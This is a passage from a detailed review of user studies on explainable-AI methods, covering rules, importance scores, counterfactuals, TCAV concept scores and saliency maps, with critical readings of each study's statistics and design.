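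For the second experiment, the researchers gave the system some wrong thresholds. For example, the correct dose was higher above 26 degrees, but the system advised a higher dose only above 31. Its advice was right two-thirds of the time. Participants first practised on 18 situations and learned after each decision whether it was correct. They then made 30 more decisions while seeing the advice and any explanation. Rules could have helped here, because a person who knew the system's threshold and had learned the correct one from practice would know when to ignore the advice.

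Accuracy did not clearly differ among the groups (p = .192), but people followed the advice more often with rules (p = .049) and with examples (p < .001) than without an explanation. The researchers had expected examples to be persuasive and rules to have little persuasive effect, since a rule only states a fact. The result for rules is fragile because it excludes one member of the rule group who followed only a third of the advice, and the researchers report that this exclusion affected the outcome.

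The paper concludes that explanations made people follow the advice more often even when it was wrong, but the measure counted right and wrong advice together. Let a be the share of right advice that people follow and b the share of wrong advice that they follow. There were only two possible doses, so anyone who rejected wrong advice decided correctly:

share of advice followed = ⅔a + ⅓b

share of correct decisions = ⅔a + ⅓(1 − b)

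Suppose an explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy then rises by 5 points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. This could be why the groups with explanations had slightly, but not significantly, higher accuracy. If the system were wrong more than half the time, the same effect would lower accuracy.

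A later study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured separately how often people followed correct and wrong advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could easily be chance (p = .515). The paper warns against treating this contrast as evidence that people could tell correct advice from wrong. That caution is justified, because the two increases are 0.23 and 0.09 on the log-odds scale, and the difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

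People who already trust an AI may also be more likely to use its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often in their decisions (r = .26), while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. This kind of correlation can't show whether the explanations increased participants' reliance on the AI.

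### Loan decisions with rules, scores, examples or counterfactuals

Van der Waa and colleagues did not test importance scores, so their results can't show whether rules work better or worse than scores. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2026) tested both. It divided 288 people from Prolific, most with little experience of loan approval, into six groups of 48. One group judged loan applications without help. Another saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: a bar chart of SHAP scores, an anchor with its precision and coverage, three similar past applications, or three counterfactuals.

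Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more, earning 12 pence for each correct decision. Cau and Spano expected the SHAP group to be the most accurate, but the effect of the scores wasn't significant (p = .035) at the .01 threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They say in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but that effect wasn't significant either (p = .015). Rules showed no sign of an effect, and direct comparisons found no significant difference between any two groups. This fits the earlier experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which anchors didn't clearly improve decisions either. With 384 decisions per group, though, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is at least 7 percentage points, so either rules or scores could have a small advantage.

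Coefficients from an exploratory analysis suggest that counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but by only about 0.03 when it was right. If that holds up, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice rather than persuading them to follow it. But people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP scores.

The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. When it was high, the odds that people followed the prediction were more than three times as large. This table combines the five groups that received advice:

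| Model's prediction | Stated confidence | Applications | Followed the model | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72.1% | 27.9% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79.2% | 20.8% |

Overall, these 240 people followed 70% of the model's correct predictions and 77% of its wrong ones. They decided 52% of the applications correctly, but would have reached 62.5% by accepting every prediction, since the model was right on five of the eight. Cau and Spano had deliberately included more of the model's mistakes than its advertised accuracy of 83% would suggest. Three mistakes are too few to generalise from, and people may have misjudged the same applicants even without the model's advice.

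The researchers also measured need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking. Among people who saw explanations, those in the upper and lower halves of the scores did not clearly differ in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = .47), and using exact scores instead of halves didn't change this. Both halves ranked the explanation as less important to their decisions than the applicant's details, but more important than the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that the trait mattered in simpler tasks, such as changing the ingredients of a meal. Cau and Spano suspect that an unfamiliar task with eleven features is hard enough to hide the difference.

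In written comments, 12 people called the rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 found them hard to understand or wanted to know the reasoning behind them. Comments on the other explanations were also split, with 11 favourable and 11 unfavourable for similar applications, 6 and 6 for counterfactuals, and 8 and 10 for SHAP scores. Critics of the SHAP scores wanted to know how the weights were derived. Several participants in the insulin experiments also wanted a causal reason for the advice, and van der Waa and colleagues believe the lack of one is the main reason their explanations didn't help more. That is plausible, but they did not test an explanation that included causes.

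### An egg cooker with six settings

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, found a large improvement in performance, though in a different kind of task, which involved Bayesian optimisation. This method finds good settings for a machine or process when nobody knows exactly how the settings affect the result. An algorithm builds an approximate model from the settings tried so far, uses it to choose the next ones, and updates it with each result. People with relevant experience can then fine-tune what the algorithm recommends.

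The researchers invented an egg cooker with six settings, among them the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. The 213 participants, again from Prolific, had up to five attempts per egg to adjust the recommended settings and get a perfect soft-boiled egg. After each attempt they learned whether the egg was under- or overcooked. Each participant cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation as well.

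The study compared three formats, with 71 people each. A bar chart showed the importance of each setting and used colour to separate the settings to adjust from those to leave alone. A list of rules made the same separation and gave a range for each setting to adjust. The third format put the content of the rules into sentences written by the language model GPT-4.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
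|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I understood how the machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |

Mental demand and effort fell, but overall task load, which combines these with four other ratings, did not change significantly. The three formats did not differ significantly in success (p = .47), number of attempts (p = .89), self-rated understanding or task load.

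The formats probably worked equally well because the researchers designed them to convey the same information. A SHAP chart and an anchor for the same loan applicant contain different facts about the model, whereas these rules and sentences contained the same ranges. The result therefore concerns presentation and doesn't imply that importance scores and rules are interchangeable in general. Even for presentation, the title claims more than the data support. The difference in success between two formats has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so one format could still have a modest advantage.

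The explanations also revealed part of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the correct yolk-to-white ratio was 0.7. The algorithm recommended 0.8, but the explanation gave a range of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers avoided putting the solution in the middle of the range, so people still had to search, but they could succeed without understanding the algorithm. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rated their understanding higher because they were succeeding.

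Practice may account for some of the gain, since the eggs without explanations always came first. The researchers varied the eggs and settings to limit this, but no group cooked all six eggs without explanations. The comparison between formats doesn't have this problem, because all three groups had the same amount of practice.

Chakraborty and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, and report that 44% of participants with successful results had tried values outside the suggested ranges. But the explanations in their experiment were always truthful. Because persuasion does no harm when the advice is good, the experiment could not reveal the problem that van der Waa and colleagues were looking for.

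### Naming the factor, predicting the advice, deciding well

A participant in the second insulin experiment might learn from the rules that the system takes heat into account. That is enough to name heat as the decisive factor on a very hot day. To predict the system's advice on a 28-degree day, she has to remember that its threshold is 31 degrees and work out how the other two factors affect the advice. To choose the right dose, she also has to know that heat matters from 26 degrees. A faithful explanation of the system would not include that number, because the system wrongly uses 31. She can learn it only from practice or from knowing about diabetes.

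The evidence that rules help people is clearest for naming the factor. The evidence on prediction is mixed. In *Rules or Weights?*, rules had an advantage only while people could see them. Participants in the insulin experiment had to predict from memory, which may be why rules didn't clearly help them. Rules didn't clearly improve decisions in either the insulin or the loan experiment. In the optimisation task, people cooked better eggs with every format, not only with rules.

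Delaunay's obesity task is still the best evidence on whether rules are better than importance scores for naming factors. None of these three experiments shows that they are. The insulin experiments had no scores, and the loan and egg experiments had both rules and scores but did not ask people to name the decisive factor.

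## Concept scores against saliency maps: the caption experiment

Kim and colleagues, who proposed the concept scores described in the first section, ran a much-cited experiment in which 50 crowdworkers judged from saliency maps whether an image classifier relied on a picture or on the caption printed at the bottom of it. The workers were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would give. None of them saw a concept score, so the experiment shows that saliency maps failed at this task but not whether people would have done better with concepts. A later review nonetheless treats it as a success for concept scores with people.

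### From example pictures to a score

The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), needs access to the inside of the model, unlike LIME and anchors. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called its activations. TCAV looks for a direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to the concept.

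Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" predictions. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations in a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface with the striped pictures mostly on one side. The concept activation vector, v, points at right angles to that surface, toward the striped side.

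For each zebra photograph x, she then works out whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". Let f(x) be the photograph's activations in the chosen layer, and let h be the function by which the rest of the network turns activations into the zebra score. The photograph's sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. In these terms, the concept score from the first section, or TCAV score, is

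TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and three zebra photographs have gradients of (2, 1), (0.5, 0) and (1, −1). Their sensitivities to stripes are 2.0, 0.3 and −0.2, and the TCAV score is 2/3 because two of the three are positive. The first photograph is almost seven times as sensitive as the second, but they count equally because a TCAV score measures how consistently a concept raises the model's score for a class, regardless of the size of the effect.

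Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. To guard against meaningless concepts, the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In an early version of the paper, the concept "lace-like" scored high for zebras, but a comparison with random concepts filtered it out.

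### Picture or caption?

Kim and colleagues wanted to test TCAV on networks for which they knew the right answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how many of the captions were wrong. A network could learn to classify from the caption alone if the captions were reliable, but would need the picture more as more captions were wrong.

The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied on the picture. They call this an approximate ground truth. It is only approximate because a network that has learned to use both picture and caption might recognise a cab without a caption and still follow the caption whenever the two conflict.

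The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the picture and the caption, and the scores closely tracked the approximate ground truth. For cabs, the picture mattered more in all four networks.

The experiment with people used two of the four networks and two kinds of saliency map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker judged a single network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map. Workers rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence. Besides the 52% accuracy, Kim and colleagues report in their conference slides that workers reached no significant consensus in more than half of the cases. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

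Fifty workers each completed six tasks, which gives 300 judgments. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if those judgments were independent, but it is probably somewhat wider because each worker answered six times. The maps may have helped a little, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

The saliency maps may even have made people's answers worse. Random guessing would score 50%, but people without maps might do better by reasonably assuming that an image classifier uses the picture. For cabs, that was always the right answer. Suppose that, for zebras and cucumbers, one of the two networks relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Then a worker who always answered "picture" would be right for four of the six combinations of class and network, or 67%. No group judged the networks without maps, so the experiment can't show whether the maps misled people or just failed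 to inform them.

### How later papers cite the result

The original paper contrasts the human experiment with TCAV. However, the saliency result includes people's mistakes in reading the maps, while the TCAV result is calculated without a human reader. A like-for-like comparison would either show people the TCAV scores or calculate an answer from the maps, for example from how much of the highlighting falls on the caption. That calculation might have done better than the workers.

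Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) go further in their review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, writing that people who saw TCAV scores were "almost always able" to give the right answer. Neither the original paper nor the slides describe such a group, and the human experiment in both involves only saliency maps. The review may be presenting the good match between TCAV scores and the approximate ground truth as a result about people.

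The review also makes two smaller errors. It reports that 52% "of users" identified what the model relied on, but 52% is the share of correct judgments, and each person made six. It also says one network relied on the text and the other on the object, which wasn't true for cabs.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which Kim co-wrote, draws a different lesson from the experiment. Ghorbani and colleagues write that it showed people given identical explanations "confidently find evidence for completely contradicting conclusions", and they use this as a reason to develop concept-based explanations. That is a strong way to describe a lack of consensus among workers whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but it at least concerns the maps they saw.

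In their own experiments with people, they tested whether the concepts found by their algorithm made sense. The algorithm finds concepts automatically by grouping similar pieces of images. Thirty participants had to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time with the algorithm's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. People can evidently recognise these concepts, though they don't always give them the same name. The experiments didn't test whether the concepts help anyone understand the network.

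The claimed benefit to people is sometimes only an expectation. *CX-ToM* (2021), a paper on explaining image recognition, says that TCAV "is expected to achieve higher human trust" than attention-based explanations because it uses high-level concepts. This is plausible, and researchers can test it. Some have since shown concept explanations to people, as in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022).

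### A repetition with GPT-5 as the judge

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the idea with letter tags instead of captions. Zebras got a "Z" in a purple square, taxis a "T" in a magenta one and cucumbers a "C" in a cyan one, each at a random size and position. The researchers trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and tested them on images with the wrong tags, such as a taxi with a "Z". If a network still recognised the taxi, it relied more on the taxi than on the tag. This is a better check than removing the captions because it puts the object and the tag in conflict.

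Ordinary TCAV scores did badly here. For the network trained without tags, they correctly showed that only the objects mattered. For the other networks, they were high for both objects and tags, even as accuracy on the wrongly tagged images fell. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV counting only the signs of the sensitivities. A person who saw two high scores could not have told which concept mattered more. People might have done well with the scores on the original caption networks, where they tracked the ground truth, but that success would not have carried over to these networks.

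For a single image, Visual-TCAV produces a heat map of where the network detects a concept and a number for how much the concept contributes to the prediction. A later version of the paper compares it with two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM makes heat maps from the activations of one layer. The comparison used 60 images of cucumbers and taxis and two networks, one trained on images without tags and one on images that all had tags, for a total of 120 explanations per method.

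The judge was GPT-5, a language model that can also read images, and no people took part. GPT-5 had to name the concept that seemed more responsible for each prediction, or answer "na" if this was unclear.

| Explanation | Correct | Could not tell | Correct when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% | 84.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.8% | 0.0% | 65.8% |

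De Santis and colleagues counted "na" as wrong. The last column leaves those cases out, which narrows Grad-CAM's gap with Visual-TCAV from 27 points to 15. Visual-TCAV leads either way, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

However, GPT-5's task differed between conditions. Visual-TCAV gave it a separate, labelled explanation for each of the two concepts, with a heat map, example images and a number for the concept's contribution to each class. It could answer by picking the concept with the larger number. The saliency methods gave it one heat map for the whole image, so it had to work out how much of the highlighting belonged to the tag and how much to the object.

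De Santis and colleagues say they reached the same conclusion about saliency maps as the earlier experiment with people, but GPT-5's answers are weaker evidence about what people would do. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on adaptations of five studies that had used human participants. They checked only whether the models ranked the explanations as people had, because models' scores often differ from people's. In one study, on improving a classifier's training data, 12 of the 14 models tended towards the human ranking, but the agreement was clearly above zero for only five. The differences between explanations had been small for people too.

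Kenny and colleagues compare this to reading two badly calibrated thermometers. They can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. GPT-5's errors could well differ between these conditions, since comparing printed numbers and judging a heat map are different skills. If it is much better than people at the first and about as good at the second, its results exaggerate the advantage of Visual-TCAV. The ranking may still hold for people, but the 98.3% does not estimate how well they would do. Kenny and colleagues recommend such models as a complement to tests with people. *ConSim* (2025), which reports tests of concept explanations on language models, likewise presents the results as an approximation that can justify later studies with humans.

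### Asking which concept mattered

In their slides, Kim and colleagues sum up what users want to ask as "Which concept mattered more?" The workers had to answer almost exactly that question, with the picture and the caption as the two concepts. This favours a method that outputs a score for each concept. Someone reading a saliency map has to decide, for instance, whether a small, bright caption outweighs a large, faint zebra, with no rule for doing so. Someone with two concept scores just has to find the larger one. For people given concept scores, the test mostly measures how accurate the scores are, because nearly everyone will choose the concept with the higher score, whether or not it is the right answer.

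The question is still reasonable. The slides give the example of a classifier that recognises doctors, and a user might well want to know whether gender influenced it. An accurate answer in terms of gender would be more useful to her than a heat map of someone's face and coat.

But the researchers also chose which concepts people would consider. They knew the caption might be a bad feature, so they defined a concept for it. Without that concept, people would have had no caption score to look at, but a saliency map might still have drawn their attention to the caption, as the highlighted patches drew attention to the snow in the wolf experiment.

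A fairer test would ask people to predict the network's output for a picture of a zebra with the caption "cab". They would have to guess with either explanation. A saliency map can highlight the caption without showing whether it is enough to change the prediction, and TCAV scores, such as 0.9 for the picture and 0.8 for the caption, don't measure how strongly each one affects the prediction. De Santis and colleagues had suitable images, since they used wrongly tagged ones to find out what their networks relied on, but they asked GPT-5 only which concept mattered more.

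## Finding biases and predicting outputs from concepts

Unlike the caption experiment, a later one showed concepts to some of its crowdworkers. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers which attributes of an image a classifier relied on. People who saw concepts that an algorithm had found got 32% of the answers right, below the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw only example images, sorted by the classifier's output, got 81% right.

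### Animals with a known bias

The images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has that pair shifted outwards. The researchers wrote software to draw the animals and set every other attribute separately: the colour of the animal and of the background (from red to blue), the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the posture.

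Leg position ranges from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so leg position alone can't distinguish the two animals between those values. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, which made colour useful to the classifier. They also linked block shape to the type of animal, but only where leg position was already enough to identify it.

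A bias in the images doesn't guarantee that the classifier learned it. To check whether it had, the researchers varied one attribute at a time and counted how often the predicted animal changed. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the classifier's response that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. An R² near zero means that changing the attribute didn't shift the output in a consistent direction.

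| Attribute | Predictions flipped | R² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | Irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 | Irrelevant |

Block shape is a borderline case. Changing it flipped the prediction hardly more often than bending the animal did, and it counts as relevant only because the change shifted predictions in a particular direction.

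### Three ways to show the classifier's behaviour

Each participant saw 50 images in one of three arrangements. The example grid had five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy, and no other explanation.

The second group saw counterfactual explanations. The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can run backwards to recover an image from its internal representation. Let z be that representation and w · z + b the output. Adding αw to z changes the output by α(w · w), and running the network backwards turns the altered z into a new image. Each row showed one animal changing step by step as the output moved from one class towards the other.

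The third group saw concepts. An algorithm split the activations of one layer into ten recurring patterns, and the researchers kept the five that correlated best with the output, though the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Each concept was shown without a name, as two rows of five images with highlighted regions.

Participants came from Prolific, spoke fluent English and held an academic degree. They didn't need to know any machine learning, because one of three short tutorial videos introduced it. Anyone who failed a comprehension test twice had to leave. The researchers replaced 145 people for this and similar reasons, then removed another 48 whose written answers showed carelessness or a serious misunderstanding. That left 192, about half of everyone who had started. The 48 included 21 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the grid group. If removing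 them affected the concept group's score, it probably raised it.

Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and earned 40 pence for each correct answer.

| Attribute | Example grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
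| Background colour | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People did significantly better with the grid than with the concepts (p < .001), while the grid and the counterfactuals did not differ significantly overall (p = .44). Counterfactuals helped more people find the leg position and the colour bias. But they also changed the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed this concluded that the background mattered.

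The concept group's score is so low that the concepts must have misled people, not just failed to inform them. Someone who answered "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. In this group, 81% called the background relevant, and only 32% called the animal's colour relevant. One participant had expected only the legs and a bit of the spine to be highlighted if leg position mattered, but found at least the whole animal highlighted in every image. Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

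Sixt and colleagues had predicted this result and designed the images partly to make overlapping attributes a problem. Their experiment is good evidence against unnamed, highlighted concepts for attributes of this kind, but much weaker evidence against concept scores with labels such as "striped", because no participant saw such scores.

### When nobody has named the bias

The question "How relevant is the animal's colour?" gave participants important help by mentioning colour, so they didn't have to think of it themselves. In practice, the person checking a model often doesn't know what to look for, which is the situation Adebayo and colleagues studied in 2022.

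The researchers first ran tests without people. They added a suspect feature to other images and measured how many switched to the category it went with in training. They counted a model as relying on the feature if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. One model estimated the age of bones from X-rays of hands. A radiologist marked regions that specialists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and the researchers computed a TCAV score for each. When they also defined a concept for the hospital tag, its score showed that the faulty model relied on the tag. Without that concept, the remaining scores looked much the same for the faulty model as for a sound one. TCAV also failed to detect reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it. Saliency maps tended to wrongly flag the sound model, but TCAV did not.

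Algorithms that find concepts by themselves may not solve this problem. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the image-cutting step of Ghorbani and colleagues' algorithm, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the blur or for a pattern of stripes. Later technical work is more promising. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to these results, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown bad features after all. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) nudges a model towards correcting its mistakes and records how its concepts change. Concepts that encode a bias tend to grow stronger when the correction is for a missed case and weaker when it is for a false alarm. Suppressing concepts substantially improved accuracy for the worst-served groups in two standard image datasets. To understand the bias, a person would still have to recognise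 what a flagged concept depicts.

The 200 people who rated models for Adebayo and colleagues were 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 people who knew the field well, 47 who knew it slightly and 52 who didn't know it at all. The published ratings combine all these groups, so they can't show how the 99 people with little or no knowledge of the field rated the models.

The finding that only concept scores worked, and only after a warning, came from the ratings of the faulty model. The median ratings of the sound model, on the same scale from 1 to 5, make it less convincing:

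| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With both concept scores and saliency maps, the median for the faulty model was one point below the median for the sound one, whether or not people had been warned. The warning seems to have made people who saw concept scores stricter about both models, which pushed the faulty model's median below the middle of the scale. These medians don't show that concepts helped people tell the two models apart better than the maps did, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to rule out a real advantage for concepts.

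Such a rating also depends on how much people mind a bias once they know about it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about attributes instead. Similarly, *When more precision is worse* (2026) reports that participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an AI had included the background of a scene in its decisions.

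### Ticking off concepts in a photograph

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested whether concepts helped 125 Mechanical Turk workers predict a model's output. On average, the workers rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

The model sorted photographs of places into categories such as "bedroom". Its explanations were lists of named concepts with weights, which makes them a cross between concepts and importance scores. In one illustration, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table takes away 1.5 and sky adds 1.3. Apart from a constant, the score of a category c is

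S(c) = Σ w(c, k) · a(k)

where w(c, k) is the weight of concept k for that category, and a(k) is 1 if the photograph contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Software updated the scores of four categories as they ticked, and they then chose the category they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images that the model had put in each category instead of concepts. The group with 32 concepts had 50 people, and each of the others had 25.

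| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Outputs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The best concept group was 4.8 percentage points ahead of the group with examples. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −10 to +20 points, so the experiment can't show which was better. Participants took longer with concepts in every version.

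The last column also measures different things. For the example images, it is the share of participants' own guesses that were right. For the concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the category that scored highest based on the concepts a person ticked, regardless of which category that person then chose. The figure therefore measures how well people recognised concepts such as beds and coffee tables. It is also generous, because the researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the model's output, so a participant who recognised every concept would have scored 100%.

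At the end, participants saw bar charts of how often lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33%, while only 6% chose 64. Existing methods draw on far larger vocabularies, in one case 1,197 concepts, though a single explanation doesn't necessarily show them all.

### Concepts in beer reviews and news

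*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit. Its system, ECO-Concept, classifies a text by measuring how strongly each of 20 concepts appears in it and adding up the weighted scores. The system learns these concepts during training rather than being given them. As it trains, the language model GPT-4o reads the passages that activate a concept most and tries to summarise what they have in common. A smaller language model then uses the summary to mark where the concept should occur in other texts. Training penalises mismatches between these marks and the places where the classifier detects the concept, which favours concepts that a language model can put into words.

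The output prediction test had 24 participants from Prolific and used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. The models classified the reviews as positive or not and sorted the articles into four subjects. Participants first classified each text without an explanation. They then saw an explanation from one of four concept methods and predicted the model's output for the same text. Three people answered each question, and the published percentages are consistent with 60 answers per method on each dataset.

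| Explanation | Beer reviews: accuracy | News: accuracy | Beer reviews: confidence (1 to 5) | News: confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% | 4.45 | 4.55 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% | 4.13 | 4.50 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% | 4.28 | 4.23 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% | 4.22 | 3.80 |

ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel, an earlier method, by one answer out of 60 on beer reviews and two on news. Its gain over no explanation was much larger, at 17.5 points on beer reviews and 15.9 on news.

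However, people saw an explanation of the same text they were being tested on. It showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between categories, and in ECO-Concept those contributions add up to the output. A reader who sees that "excessive sweetness" and "unpleasant taste" contributed most can easily tell that the model classified the beer review as negative. Hase and Bansal (2020) used separate cases for explanation and testing to prevent this.

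The scores suggest that people inferred the models' outputs from the explanations they were shown. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which each model was right 80% to 90% of the time. Someone who always gave the correct category would therefore match at most 90% of a model's outputs, yet people matched 98% of ECO-Concept's outputs on beer reviews. They must have predicted some of its mistakes, most likely from the explanations. The experiment shows that people can read these explanations, but not that they learned anything they could apply to the next review.

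### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who names the concepts | How many people see | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | Nobody | 5 | Example images with outputs |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | People who labelled a dataset | 8, 16 or 32 | Example images with outputs |
| Sun and colleagues | A language model | The top few (3 in the paper's illustrations) | No explanation |

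The studies probably disagree largely because they compared concepts with different things. Concepts did well compared with no explanation, but about equally or worse compared with examples. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had compared their concept groups with random guessing among four categories, which scores 25%, their 64% would have looked like a great success. If Sun and colleagues had let one group study a set of reviews with the model's outputs, that group might well have beaten 81% too.

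Names also matter, though no one has tested the same concepts with and without them. The participants who saw unnamed highlights had to guess what each one stood for, and mostly guessed wrong. In the experiment on texts, GPT-4o wrote the labels for all four methods, and accuracy rose with each method, even though GPT-4o sometimes returned "No relation found" instead of a label.

A concept with a clear name can still be a poor guide to the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier twice, using concepts from a different collection of labelled photographs each time. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other. Anyone can understand "road", but it reflects the second collection more than how the classifier recognises a hockey arena.

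The number of concepts seems to matter least for accuracy. Increasing it from 8 to 32 made people slower and worse at recognising each concept but barely changed the share of outputs they predicted correctly, perhaps because a longer list gives them more evidence to use when they miss a concept. A short list is still preferable because it takes less effort, but scores in the first experiment were low even with only five concepts.

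### Recognising a concept is a different test

Many researchers who propose a new concept method test only whether people recognise its concepts. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) did this with 58 participants in *ConEx*. Their method uses a language model to list attributes of each category, such as a hornbill's "yellow beak", then locates them in photographs and shows how much each contributed to a prediction. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose up to three matches, or none, from five candidate concepts, each illustrated by typical images. They also said which candidates they recognised and described those in one or two words.

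| Method | Matched the right concept | Concepts people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

ACE is the algorithm by Ghorbani and colleagues, and MCD is another automatic method. ConEx came first both in how many concepts people thought they recognised and in how many they matched correctly. People thought they recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, but matched far fewer of them correctly. So even in a test of recognition, people's feeling that a concept makes sense is a poor guide to whether they can identify it.

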